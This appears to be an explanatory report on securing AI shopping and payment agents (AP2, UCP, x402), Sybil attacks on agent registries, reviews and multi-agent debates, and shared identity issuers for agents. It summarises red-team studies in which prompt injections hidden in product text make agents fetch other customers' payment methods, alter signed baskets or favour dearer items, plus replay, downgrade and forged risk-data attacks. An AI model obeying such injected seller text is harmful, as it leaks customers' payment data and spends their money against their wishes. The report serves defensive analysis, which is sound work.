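Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) concentrates on the purchase. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two signed authorisations called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy specific items, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. With the customer present, the $50 order would go as follows.

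1. The shop writes out the final order, including the price, and signs it.

2. The agent prepares both mandates. Each includes a hash of the signed order, a short value computed from its contents that changes if anything in the order changes.

3. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows the customer the order and the payment. If the customer approves, it has the mandates signed, either with the customer's own credential or by a company that the other parties trust to vouch for its users.

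4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which holds the customer's payment methods, much as a digital wallet does. The provider verifies the mandate and releases a payment credential limited to this purchase. A card network may verify the mandate as well.

5. The agent gives the shop the Checkout Mandate and the payment credential. The shop checks that the hash matches the order it signed, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to that order.

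6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which each contain a hash of the mandate they accepted or rejected.

Both mandates contain H(C), the hash of the signed order C. If the shop raises the price to $80 after the customer has approved, the new order C′ has a different hash, and both mandates fail the check.

In the autonomous mode, the customer signs "open" mandates in advance and is not present for the purchase. These mandates contain the agent's public key and limits such as a maximum price and a list of permitted shops. When the agent finds a suitable camera, it signs the final mandates with its own key. The shop and the credential provider check the customer's signature, the agent's signature and every limit that applies to them. This is a signed delegation chain with two links. The AP2 specification does not cover longer chains, in which one shopping agent passes the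 job to another.

AP2 is much better than Visa's scheme at showing what the customer approved. It shows less about the agent when the customer is present, because the customer's approval doesn't depend on which agent delivers it. If a company signs for the customer, the approval is only as reliable as that company's sign-in checks. A shop could use both schemes together.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) standardises the rest of the sale, such as catalogues and changes to a basket, and supports AP2's mandates through an extension. UCP requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the whole order with the shop's signature, so the mandate's signature also covers the shop's. Shops can use UCP without the extension, so even a full count of shops that use UCP wouldn't show how many check mandates.

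AP2 had little visible use in mid-2026. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment and noted that Google's published code covers only part of the protocol. PayPal describes ways it could apply AP2, but these plans are not evidence of use.

### Reusing or bypassing a valid approval

Researchers have mostly attacked these payment schemes without trying to break the cryptography. Some reuse a genuine approval or exploit software that fails to check it properly, and others mislead the agent before anyone signs.

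In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested reuse in a simulation at eBay by submitting valid mandates a second time or redirecting them to another merchant. A verifier that checked only the signature and expiry date stopped none of these attacks. One that accepted each mandate only once, and only for the task and merchant it named, stopped all of them. These results were predictable, because the researchers designed both verifiers and a verifier that keeps no record of used mandates cannot detect a repeat. The more useful finding is that the extra checks took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second, so speed is not a good reason to omit them.

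Version 0.2 of AP2, released in April 2026, added defences against reuse. Aviv and colleagues showed that an attacker might remove them. When the agent searches for a shop, the attacker replies with an address that differs from the official AP2 address by one character, a digit 1 in place of a letter l. If the agent compares the two addresses only loosely, it falls back to the older version. Every later signature is valid, but the transaction lacks the newer protections.

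Aviv and colleagues also demonstrated an attack by the thief with a stolen card. The thief runs a shopping agent and controls a field called "risk data", which Google's sample code sends unsigned alongside the Payment Mandate. The thief enters a low risk score and falsely states that the cardholder has already passed an extra check, such as a one-time code. The credential provider and the payment processor accept this data and skip the check. Putting the field inside the signed mandate would not be enough if the thief's agent wrote it, so the researchers also require it to come from an authorised source.

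The researchers ran these demonstrations on a testbed they built, since there was no real deployment to test. The results show that such attacks can work but don't measure how often they would. The study lists 48 threats and rates eight as high risk.

Flaws in the published code are a more immediate concern, because developers may copy it. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, found 14 flaws in AP2's sample code. In one, the credential provider verifies the mandate but not who is presenting it. In others, two requests that arrive at nearly the same moment can both spend one payment token. Another nearly defeats the signatures. If the list of trusted certificate issuers is empty, the software accepts any issuer, so an attacker could sign with a key that nobody vouched for. Only the Python version has this flaw, and the Go version handles an empty list correctly.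 Louck demonstrated one flaw on a running system and found the rest by reading the code.

An agent can pay in stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of an ordinary one, using x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The agent sends the shop a signed payment authorisation, and a third company usually submits it to the blockchain. A mandate may specify the order and name the company allowed to submit the payment. But *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the program controlling the currency checks only what the customer's wallet signed. In x402's most common form, that is the payer, payee, amount, period of validity and a random number, so the program does not check the order or which company submits the payment.

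A stranger who copies such an authorisation can't redirect the $50, because the signature fixes the payee. But the stranger may be able to use it to pay for a different $50 order at the same shop, if the shop matches payments by amount alone. In one study, You and colleagues tried this substitution with 300 simulated mandates on local copies of the real software, and it worked every time. When they replaced the random number with a hash of the order's terms, it never worked. Of 26,653 real authorisations they sampled from one blockchain, 98.7 per cent had used a method open to anyone holding the signature. That figure measures exposure, and the study does not report any theft or misuse of these payments.

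### Misleading the agent before it signs

A shopping agent's model reads the seller's product descriptions when it decides what to buy, which exposes it to prompt injection. AP2's designers accept that they cannot prevent prompt injection and rely on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash for *Whispers of Wealth*, the first published red-team study of AP2, and asked it for basketball shoes. The agent never ranked an irrelevant product first in ten trials with ordinary descriptions, but when one product's description contained a hidden instruction, it ranked that product first in all ten trials. In a second test, a malicious user obtained other customers' payment details in two of ten trials. Ten trials are enough to establish the first effect, but the true success rate of the second attack could be anywhere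 from about 6 to 51 per cent. The ranking attack did not complete a purchase, which the customer would still have had to approve.

Louck and colleagues ran a larger study on AP2's unmodified sample code, version 0.2. In the first of three attacks, a seller's product text included an instruction to look up another customer's payment methods, and the agent did so in 90 per cent of 50 trials. In the second, the seller used the text to make the agent alter the basket, for example by adding an item or changing a price, and 56 per cent of 50 trials produced a validly signed basket that did not match what the shop had displayed. In the third, the text made a false claim instead of giving an instruction, such as that the cheaper of two products had been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. The agent recommended the more expensive product in 73.3 per cent of 90 trials.

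The researchers had refined the wording of these attacks, so the rates show what a persistent seller could achieve against these models, not what a typical dishonest listing would. The first attack succeeded in 32 per cent of trials in its first round and 60 per cent in its second. The third rate also comes from a newer model than the other two, and the same trick worked on the older model only 23.3 per cent of the time.

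Aviv and colleagues worked through the example of the $80 camera. The customer's agent includes a helper agent that compares each proposed mandate with the customer's request, but an update to its instructions makes it accept differences that the transaction seems to justify. The seller's terms state that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "authorization headroom". The seller's pricing tool then returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent copies the range into the open mandate without restricting who may be paid. The helper agent doesn't object, so the customer sees no warning and approves. The seller charges $80, and all the signatures are genuine.

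AP2's limits work only if somebody fills them in correctly. Here the seller had influenced the limit, and in the sample agent that Louck and colleagues tested, the developers had left the limits empty. Ordinary code that rejected any maximum above the customer's original $50 would have stopped this attack, provided it took the figure from the customer's words rather than the agent's summary.

### Dishonest sellers and fake shops

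The false claim about a discontinued product is the hardest of these attacks to prevent, because nothing in the order is inconsistent. The shop displayed the product at that price, and the agent chose it. Louck and colleagues tested this attack on models from several companies.

| Model | Share of trials in which it recommended the dearer product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
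| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Claude Opus 5 often checked availability with the seller or suggested a third product, so models can learn to treat such claims as something to verify. Larger models were not reliably safer. The effect also appeared in two unrelated agent systems. The added sentence changed the choice in 30 of 30 trials in one and 29 of 30 in the other, compared with none of 30 in either system without it.

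Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest version of the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the same sentence, it followed the claim in all 12 trials. The second result is the relevant one for shopping agents because they normally get product information by fetching it.

Louck and colleagues propose asking the customer to confirm whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest match. This rule flagged all 68 successful attacks they checked, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product in which the customer had stated no budget. Stating a budget stops these interruptions, but it also removes the protection for purchases below that amount. A seller could move a customer with a $100 budget from a $60 camera to a $95 one without triggering a request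 for confirmation.

All of this assumes a real shop that lies about its goods. A list of permitted payees works well against a fake shop, which lies about who it is. When Louck and colleagues applied AP2's own payee check to 634 baskets in which the payment had been redirected to an attacker, the check rejected all of them. But a customer who asks for the best price anywhere can't provide such a list. A fake shop can then sign its orders as validly as a real one, and AP2 would record that the customer agreed to pay it.

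An agent may also send money to the wrong place without choosing a fake shop. Louck studied a marketplace where a listing for a payment service claimed that marketplace policy required all payments to go to a particular address, which belonged to the attacker. In 1,440 trials on eight models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and a Mistral model obeyed almost every time and GPT-4o did so in 68 per cent of cases, while two Claude models and Gemini Pro never did. Most of these models are now old. The same marketplace software also asked the seller's server where to send the payment and accepted any address it returned, a flaw that did not involve a model.

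### Who bears the loss

Legislators wrote the present rules for people who use cards themselves. In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority from the cardholder and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A thief's use of a stolen card number fits this definition whether or not an agent placed the order.

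After the cardholder's bank refunds a charge for an online sale, the card networks' rules usually let it recover the money from the shop through a chargeback. If the cardholder passed an extra check at the time of sale, the bank usually bears the loss instead. The false "risk data" in Aviv and colleagues' demonstration could therefore affect who pays as well as whether the charge goes through. The shop could argue that it relied on a completed check, while the bank could argue that no check took place.

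The $80 camera is a harder case because the customer appointed the agent and approved a limit of $80, so the shop and the bank could argue that the purchase was authorised. The customer could reply that the shop obtained the approval by deception. The customer might have a claim against the shop for the deception, or against the agent's provider for ignoring the $50 instruction, but neither is as simple as a refund for a stolen card. The outcome may depend on how courts apply apparent authority to AI agents, which South and colleagues consider unclear.

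American customers have less protection with debit cards, because they can lose $500 or more if they report an unauthorised payment late. A bank may also treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave someone the means to make it and never told the bank to stop. In the European Union, customers usually bear at most €50 of the loss, but gross negligence can remove that cap. A bank and its customer could easily disagree about whether giving card details to an agent is negligent. Ordinarily no bank can reverse a stablecoin transfer, so the customer has to persuade the recipient to return the money.

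The parties also disagree about how much a signed mandate should settle. PayPal wants people and companies, such as the user, the merchant or the card issuer, to be responsible rather than the agent, and it expects signed records to make disputes predictable. Its list doesn't mention the company that runs the agent. Louck and colleagues object that a valid signature does not show that the customer's wishes produced the decision. In the case of the $80 camera, a mandate is good evidence of what the customer approved on the screen, but poor evidence of how the $80 limit got there. AP2's specification explains how to verify the records in a dispute but leaves resolving it to others. Aviv and colleagues note that the mandate for a marketplace purchase may name only the marketplace, not the seller who set the terms.

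### Recorded fraud and predicted fraud

The AP2 studies used invented customers and simulated payments, so they contain no recorded losses. The false agent visits that Cequence counted at one marketplace were real attacks, but failed logins rather than purchases. Debi and colleagues cite IBM's estimate that an average data breach costs $4.4 million and Verizon's finding that credential abuse contributes to 22 per cent of breaches. Both figures cover breaches of every kind and do not isolate purchases by agents.

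Forecasts by sellers of fraud prevention deserve the same caution as their surveys. Visa expects its protocol to cut fraud and chargebacks, but it has an interest in predicting this, and its overview gives no measurement from before and after a shop adopted the protocol. Such a measurement would be difficult at present because the shop and the bank may have no record that an agent was involved in a disputed payment if the agent used an ordinary browser and did not identify itself.

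## One attacker with many identities

A shopping agent that knows nothing about a seller may rely on other agents' ratings. This only works if the ratings come from different parties, but the seller may have written all of them under different names. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to gain influence. It can distort any process that counts agents, including votes, debates and reputation scores.

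The attacker can invent many agents like "Admin Helper" without impersonating anyone real. Each can have its own name and private key, so checking its signatures will correctly show that the agent voting today is the one that registered yesterday. But the attacker falsely claims that the agents are independent of one another, and signatures are no evidence of that.

### Why an open system can't count its members

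The standard analysis is Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research. Douceur distinguishes entities, the parties that actually exist, from identities, the names they present. He assumes that every message arrives and that nobody can break the cryptography, conditions that favor the defender.

1. A verifier receives only messages from distant parties. It can learn whether two identities belong to different entities from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from other members.

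2. Suppose there is no trusted authority. The verifier's own test has to be something that two entities can do and one can't, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute.

3. Entities have unequal resources. If the puzzle is easy enough for a laptop, an attacker with the computing power of 1,000 laptops can present 1,000 identities.

4. The verifier has to test everyone at once. Otherwise the attacker can solve a puzzle for one identity, then reuse the same computer for the next, without limit.

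5. Relying on other members doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, an attacker who already has q accepted identities can use them to admit any number of new ones.

6. Even an attacker with one ordinary computer can exploit poor coordination. If honest members test newcomers at different times, the attacker can show a different identity to each group of q members. With C honest members, this gets C/q identities accepted, rounded down.

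A system without an authority is therefore safe only if its members have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all newcomers at the same time, and each newcomer needs more members to vouch for it than there are faulty parties in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale. They are no more realistic for AI agents, whose operators can rent computing power by the hour.

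*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification by a trusted party or offered no solution. Another defense is to make identities expensive. A rich attacker can still buy many, which is consistent with Douceur's argument, but the expense may be enough of a deterrent where the gain from cheating is small.

Other defenses use social links. In *AgentValve* (2026), a design for payments between agents, honest agents extend limited amounts of trust to others. An attacker can create a thousand agents that trust each other, but this does not increase the trust that honest agents have extended to the attacker's group. How well the limit works depends on how well honest agents choose whom to trust, and an honest newcomer that nobody knows has as much trouble gaining trust as a forged one.

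### Outvoting ten honest agents

Suppose ten honest agents decide by simple majority whether to approve a supplier. An attacker who registers eleven agents has 11 of the 21 votes and wins regardless of how the honest agents vote.

Some protocols let honest members agree even when others lie or tell different members different things. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gives the classical condition that, in a fully connected group of N members, B of them faulty, a protocol can guarantee agreement only if N ≥ 3B + 1. Ten honest agents can therefore tolerate four forged ones, because the group has 14 members and needs at least 13. A fifth forged agent brings the group to 15 members, but agreement can then be guaranteed only with at least 16.

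Five forged agents can defeat the more sophisticated protocol, while defeating a simple majority vote takes eleven. This is because the vote relies on someone trustworthy to collect the ballots and announce the same count to everyone, and the protocol has to work without such a person. Defeating the protocol also gives the attacker less than winning the vote does, since the honest agents may fail to agree but the attacker doesn't necessarily get to choose the outcome.

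If the ten honest agents test newcomers at different times and require only two vouchers for each, one attacker with an ordinary computer may easily get five identities, by Douceur's formula (10/2 = 5).

An attack is profitable when n × c < G, where n is the number of identities needed, c is the cost of each and G is the gain. If winning the vote is worth $1,000, an attack that needs eleven identities is profitable when each costs less than about $91. If stalling the protocol is also worth $1,000, an attack that needs five is profitable when each costs less than $200. The attacker may also be able to reuse the identities. Eleven agents that take part in 50 votes cost a fiftieth as much per vote, so a registration fee that looks high for one decision may be low when spread over a year of votes.

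### What cheap names do to reputation

An attacker can also cheat under one name and then return under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this with a large population of players who are paired at random in each round. If both players cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can look up what each name has done before, but changing names is free.

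If players couldn't change names, punishing a cheat in the next round would be enough to keep nearly everyone honest. When players can change names freely, a cheat can avoid the punishment by returning as an apparent newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any cheating, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

A better strategy is to require newcomers to cooperate while letting established players sometimes cheat them without punishment. Someone who cheats and then changes names has to go through this treatment again, which removes the gain from cheating.

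Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes and can change names freely, no stable set of strategies yields an average payoff per round significantly above 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. With fixed names, the average is almost 1. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the payoff is about 0.95, so letting players change names freely lowers it by roughly 5 per cent. Honest newcomers bear this loss.

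An entry fee would make the dues explicit, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out an honest player with little money.

The model assumes that the public record is accurate. An attacker with many identities can also corrupt that record, because the false agents can write each other's reviews.

### Registrations and reviews on ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents and publishing reviews of them on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. Anyone can register an agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the registrations and reviews on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 until 13 May. It reports 173,473 registered agents.

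| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

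Few registrations lead to an agent that even claims to offer a service. But an empty registration is not necessarily part of an attack, since the owner may be reserving a name. Platforms also register agents for other people. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

The reviews are better evidence of Sybil attacks. The registry forbids an agent's owner or operator from reviewing the agent, but the owner can evade this rule by opening a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first money from the same source, directly or through other wallets. They excluded money from smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but a shared source is still only a proxy for common control, because unrelated people can get their first coins from the same exchange.

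Their conclusion also rests on evidence other than funding. Members of the largest groups moved systematically from agent to agent, giving similar scores under the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. At least 98.7 per cent of the reviews on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid the agent or given it a task.

Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

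At these prices, the cost condition offers almost no protection. A single top rating was enough to lift the median agent's score above 90 out of 100. On Base this cost $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times as much. Those payments are a rough guide to what a good score might be worth, and Xiong and colleagues did not trace any customer's losses to a false score. The standard includes a warning against averaging unfiltered reviews, and other services are meant to judge the reviewers, but the researchers found that this layer of services didn't yet exist.

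### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. On 31 January, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Moltbook's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. Moltbook didn't limit how fast people could register agents, so a short program could have added millions. A few such programs could account for most of the total, so a typical owner may have had far fewer than 88. There may also have been fewer than 17,000 people, because the figure counts accounts and one person may have had several. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 agents that posted or commented, about 12 per cent of those registered.

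Someone who owns 88 agents is carrying out an attack if they use them to vote for the same post or present them as 88 independent participants. Owning the agents is not an attack in itself.

People could also post as agents. Moltbook had no way to check whether a post came from an AI model or from a person with a simple script, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who bypassed Moltbook's agent verification to run spam and prompt-injection campaigns. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The registration figures support the claim about fleets but don't show how many posts people wrote themselves.

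The open database also exposed the API key of every registered agent, so an outsider could have taken over any account. Unlike a Sybil attack, such a takeover would have worked even if each agent had belonged to a different person. Wiz reported the problem to Moltbook's maintainer on the evening of 31 January, and the last fix came a little over three hours later. Moltbook then went offline for about 44 hours and reset all the keys. Wiz doesn't report whether anyone else had taken the old keys.

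*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people were directing. The usual software wakes an agent at regular intervals, so Li treated regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous and 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, with the rest in between. The irregular accounts were the first to return after the shutdown. This fits Li's interpretation, but every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand, so their early return may only show which owners were paying attention.

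Irregular timing is weak evidence that a person is involved. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the most active agents and found that 99 acted at irregular intervals but typically left less than four minutes between actions, which suggests automation. That study included comments, while Li used only the times of posts, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Li's clearest evidence of a Sybil attack is a group of four accounts that wrote 32 per cent of all comments, with timing coordinated to within a second.

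### Forged majorities among language models

An attacker needs enough identities to win the count in a vote, but a few may be enough in a discussion because they can persuade the other participants. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some runs, one or three of the agents kept arguing for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each honest agent for its answer.

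Without an attacker, 0.6 per cent of the honest agents ended with the false answer. With one attacker, 44.8 per cent did, and with three, 60.5 per cent did. In the runs with three, about four of the seven honest agents had therefore changed sides on average. Together with the three attackers, about seven of the ten agents would have voted for the false answer.

The first hostile agent caused most of the damage, so adding more identities helped the attacker comparatively little. A person reading the chat would have underestimated the problem, because with three attackers, honest agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6 per cent of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 per cent. Nobody had warned the honest agents or asked them to check facts, and the six models tested did not include the leading commercial ones.

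The number of dishonest agents mattered more when one agent made the decision after reading five others' answers. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that most models withstood one or two dishonest advisers, but that accuracy collapsed when three of the five were dishonest. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old.

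An attacker may not have to register the extra agents. *MAD-Spear* (Cui and Du, 2025) describes an attack in which one compromised agent writes a message that looks like several agents' separate answers, and the other agents mistake it for wide agreement. Stricter registration wouldn't help, because the extra agents exist only in the text. Ordinary software could reduce the problem by labelling each message with its authenticated sender and counting one answer per sender.

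Forged agents might also claim to belong to the same group as their target. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer that all seven other participants supported. The models adopted it in 13.3 per cent of cases when the participants had no group label, 16.7 per cent when the label matched the model's own group, and 7.6 per cent when it didn't. Asking the models to reason first removed most of this difference. An attacker can therefore gain a modest advantage by faking the label, which takes no effort.

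Protocols with a one-third limit don't automatically work for language models either. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of agents could settle on a number. Even with no hostile agents, only 41.6 per cent of runs ended in valid agreement. When one to four hostile agents joined eight honest ones, the groups mostly ran out of time and seldom agreed on a wrong value.

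Anand and Pappas found similar failures among 15 honest agents running on a small model, under conditions well inside the range where agreement is possible in theory. When they added a filter that discarded the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them, the agents agreed almost every time. The hostile agents proposed extreme numbers and didn't know about the filter, so a cleverer attacker might evade it. The filter also can't sort answers that aren't numbers.

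The filter needs an upper limit on the number of hostile agents to determine how many proposals to discard. A Sybil attacker can exceed any such limit if registration is open. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that any claim that a system can tolerate a certain fraction of bad agents is incomplete without rules that define who counts as a member.

### One credential per person

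A personhood credential is a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person who has received only one, without revealing who they are. Friedman and Resnick proposed an early version called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier.

1. A person creates a new key pair, disguises the public key mathematically, and sends it to an issuer with a request signed under their real name.

2. The issuer checks that this person hasn't already received an identifier for the same community, then signs the disguised key.

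3. The person removes the disguise, and the issuer's signature remains valid on the key underneath. Other members can check the signature, but not even the issuer can tell whose key it is.

This is consistent with Douceur's result, because the issuer is a trusted authority. It limits what one person can do. If Moltbook had counted votes by credential, its 1.5 million agents would have had at most about 17,000 votes. In the example with ten honest agents, an attacker with one credential would have one vote in eleven.

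The credential's limit applies to people, so a service has to decide separately how many agents each person may run. A business with 500 legitimate agents would need a different rule. The credential also can't show whether a person or a model wrote a post, or whether an agent is honest. Real people can also work together. In *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) warn that colluding agents from different organisations could outvote an honest minority.

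An attacker can also rent other people's credentials. To outvote the ten honest agents, the attacker would need ten besides their own. At $20 each, these would cost $200, still much less than the $1,000 gain.

The privacy protection is incomplete because the issuer knows who has asked for a credential. If a new identifier appears in the community a minute later, the issuer can guess whose it is, so Friedman and Resnick advise people to wait a random length of time before using their credentials. Treating all auction sites as one community, with one identifier per person, would make it harder to escape a bad record, but it would also let anyone connect a person's activity across those sites.

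Any way of checking that applicants are real and distinct will exclude some people. Requiring government documents excludes people who have none, and requiring biometric scans excludes people who can't or won't provide them. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", gatherings at which each person who attends gets one online persona. These require no documents, but people who can't travel or are working that day would struggle to attend.

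A lost key is difficult to replace without weakening either the limit or the anonymity. The issuer can't cancel the old identifier, because it doesn't know which one belongs to the person asking. If it refuses to issue another, an honest person permanently loses access to the community, but if it agrees, anyone can get a second identity by falsely reporting a loss.

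## Who can vouch for an agent

Every check of an agent's identity ends with the verifier trusting some party or device without further proof. For example, a hotel can check a traveller's signature against a public key, and a sign-in provider can confirm whose key it is, but the hotel then has to trust the provider. A party or device trusted in this way is called a root of trust. Inside one company, the root of trust is usually the company's own directory. Two companies have no directory in common, and some researchers blame the lack of a shared root of trust for impersonation between agents.

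Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) write in *Agentic AI Security*, a survey of threats, that attackers exploit "the absence of centralized identity and trust management" to assume false roles. They build on Ko and colleagues, who give the example of a hospital's diagnostic agent working with a pharmaceutical company's agent. Because the hospital's agent has no shared authority to consult, the company's agent can pose as a senior medical director and cite invented guidelines. The hospital's agent then recommends expensive drugs over equally effective generics.

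Neither paper tests this claim. In their summary table, Ko and colleagues mark the lack of a global authority as a problem that no earlier work had shown. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents from different organisations have no common issuer of identities.
2. Verifiers therefore have to rely on what agents say about themselves.
3. A common issuer would end that reliance and make impersonation much harder.

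### Issuers that agents already share

The traveller's agent and the hotel already rely on common issuers to confirm who controls a domain name. Browsers and similar software come with a list of dozens of certificate authorities, run by companies, governments and non-profits. To get a certificate, the hotel proves to any one of them that it controls its domain. An industry body sets rules for how they check this, and browser makers can drop an authority that breaks them. Since 2018, Chrome has also required new certificates to appear in public logs, where domain owners can look for certificates they never requested.

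A certificate from these issuers shows only that a key belongs to whoever controls a domain. It doesn't show which of the company's agents is calling, whom the agent acts for, or what role it has.

Some certificates also vouch for a company's legal name, which is difficult because two companies can legally share one. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and got a valid certificate in that name, even though the well-known payment company Stripe was registered in another state.

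The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system of unique 20-character codes that banks and regulators use to tell companies apart. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) names GLEIF among several organisations working on ways to verify agents and record human approval. For these codes to help identify agents, someone would still have to link each agent to its company's code.

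Agents also have their own identity issuers, such as Visa's directory of shopping agents and Microsoft's Entra, but each helps only the verifiers that use it. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that federal agencies had no unified way to establish the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

So agents from different organisations do share issuers for domain names, but usually not for anything more specific.

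### Relying on what agents say about themselves

Without a common issuer, a verifier such as the hotel could exchange keys with a travel company when they sign a contract, or it could refuse to deal with strangers. But if every pair among n companies has to exchange keys, that takes n(n − 1)/2 exchanges, which is 45 for ten companies and 499,500 for a thousand. With a common issuer, a thousand companies need only a thousand registrations.

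Many verifiers rely on weak evidence. The OpenID Foundation group told NIST that many agent risks come from poor trust management, such as improvised lists of approved agents, unsigned descriptions and weak ways of revoking access. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) considers self-description suitable for a closed marketplace but not for an open network.

Verifiers that have a common issuer also accept weak evidence, so the lack of one doesn't fully explain why verifiers accept it. ServiceNow managed its customers' user accounts, yet its chatbot identified employees by email address alone. The agent Ash could see an account number that Discord had assigned, but it trusted a display name.

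### What a common issuer would and wouldn't stop

A common issuer would help most against an attacker who copies a known agent's name but lacks its credential, as long as verifiers required a signature.

It would have done little about the Drift theft, in which Salesforce received genuine tokens. In the BluePhishing demonstration, Microsoft's own directory issued credentials to the attacker's agents after an employee approved them. The malicious research assistant in Unit 42's test used its real identity throughout. In all three cases, the verifier already accepted the issuer or the identity.

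These cases don't show that central management makes impersonation worse, because companies in mid-2026 mostly ran their agents internally, and most incidents would be expected there anyway. Nobody has compared similar groups of agents with and without a common issuer.

A common issuer also has to learn who its applicants are. If it accepts whatever they write on a form, the verifier is still relying on agents' own claims, even though the issuer has signed them. In Ko and colleagues' hospital example, the issuer would need to know who the medical director is, which the hospital is much better placed to know than a global registry.

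Ko and colleagues complain that organisations lack a "common authority", but as a remedy they propose federated authentication, in which organisations agree to accept each other's identity checks. They don't ask for a global registry, and they distinguish their proposed system for arbitrating conflicts between organisations from a hierarchical authority. Chhabra and colleagues, who build on this paper, therefore go beyond what it proposes when they use the word "centralized".

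### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers trusted to vouch for any website. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one on 10 July that covered Google's sites. Anyone who held that certificate and could redirect a victim's internet traffic could pose as Gmail over an apparently secure connection. Investigators traced its use to about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran.

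DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google certificate and didn't make the break-in public. The certificate came to light on 28 August, after Chrome warned a user in Iran. Chrome carried its own list of acceptable keys for Google's sites, so it could reject the certificate even though DigiNotar had signed it.

By then, cancelling individual certificates wasn't enough, because DigiNotar couldn't be sure it knew about all the forged ones. Browser makers stopped trusting the company altogether. This also affected honest customers, including the Dutch government, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give customers there time to switch. DigiNotar went bankrupt within a month of the discovery.

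The Dutch government could switch certificate authorities because others existed. If one authority vouched for every agent, revoking trust in it would stop them all, so verifiers would be under heavy pressure to keep trusting it after a break-in.

But adding issuers adds risk if each can vouch for any name. Suppose there are 100 issuers, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a serious break-in each year. The chance that at least one has a break-in that year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. Restricting each issuer to certain names would limit the damage, since an intruder at a Dutch issuer could not then have vouched for Google.

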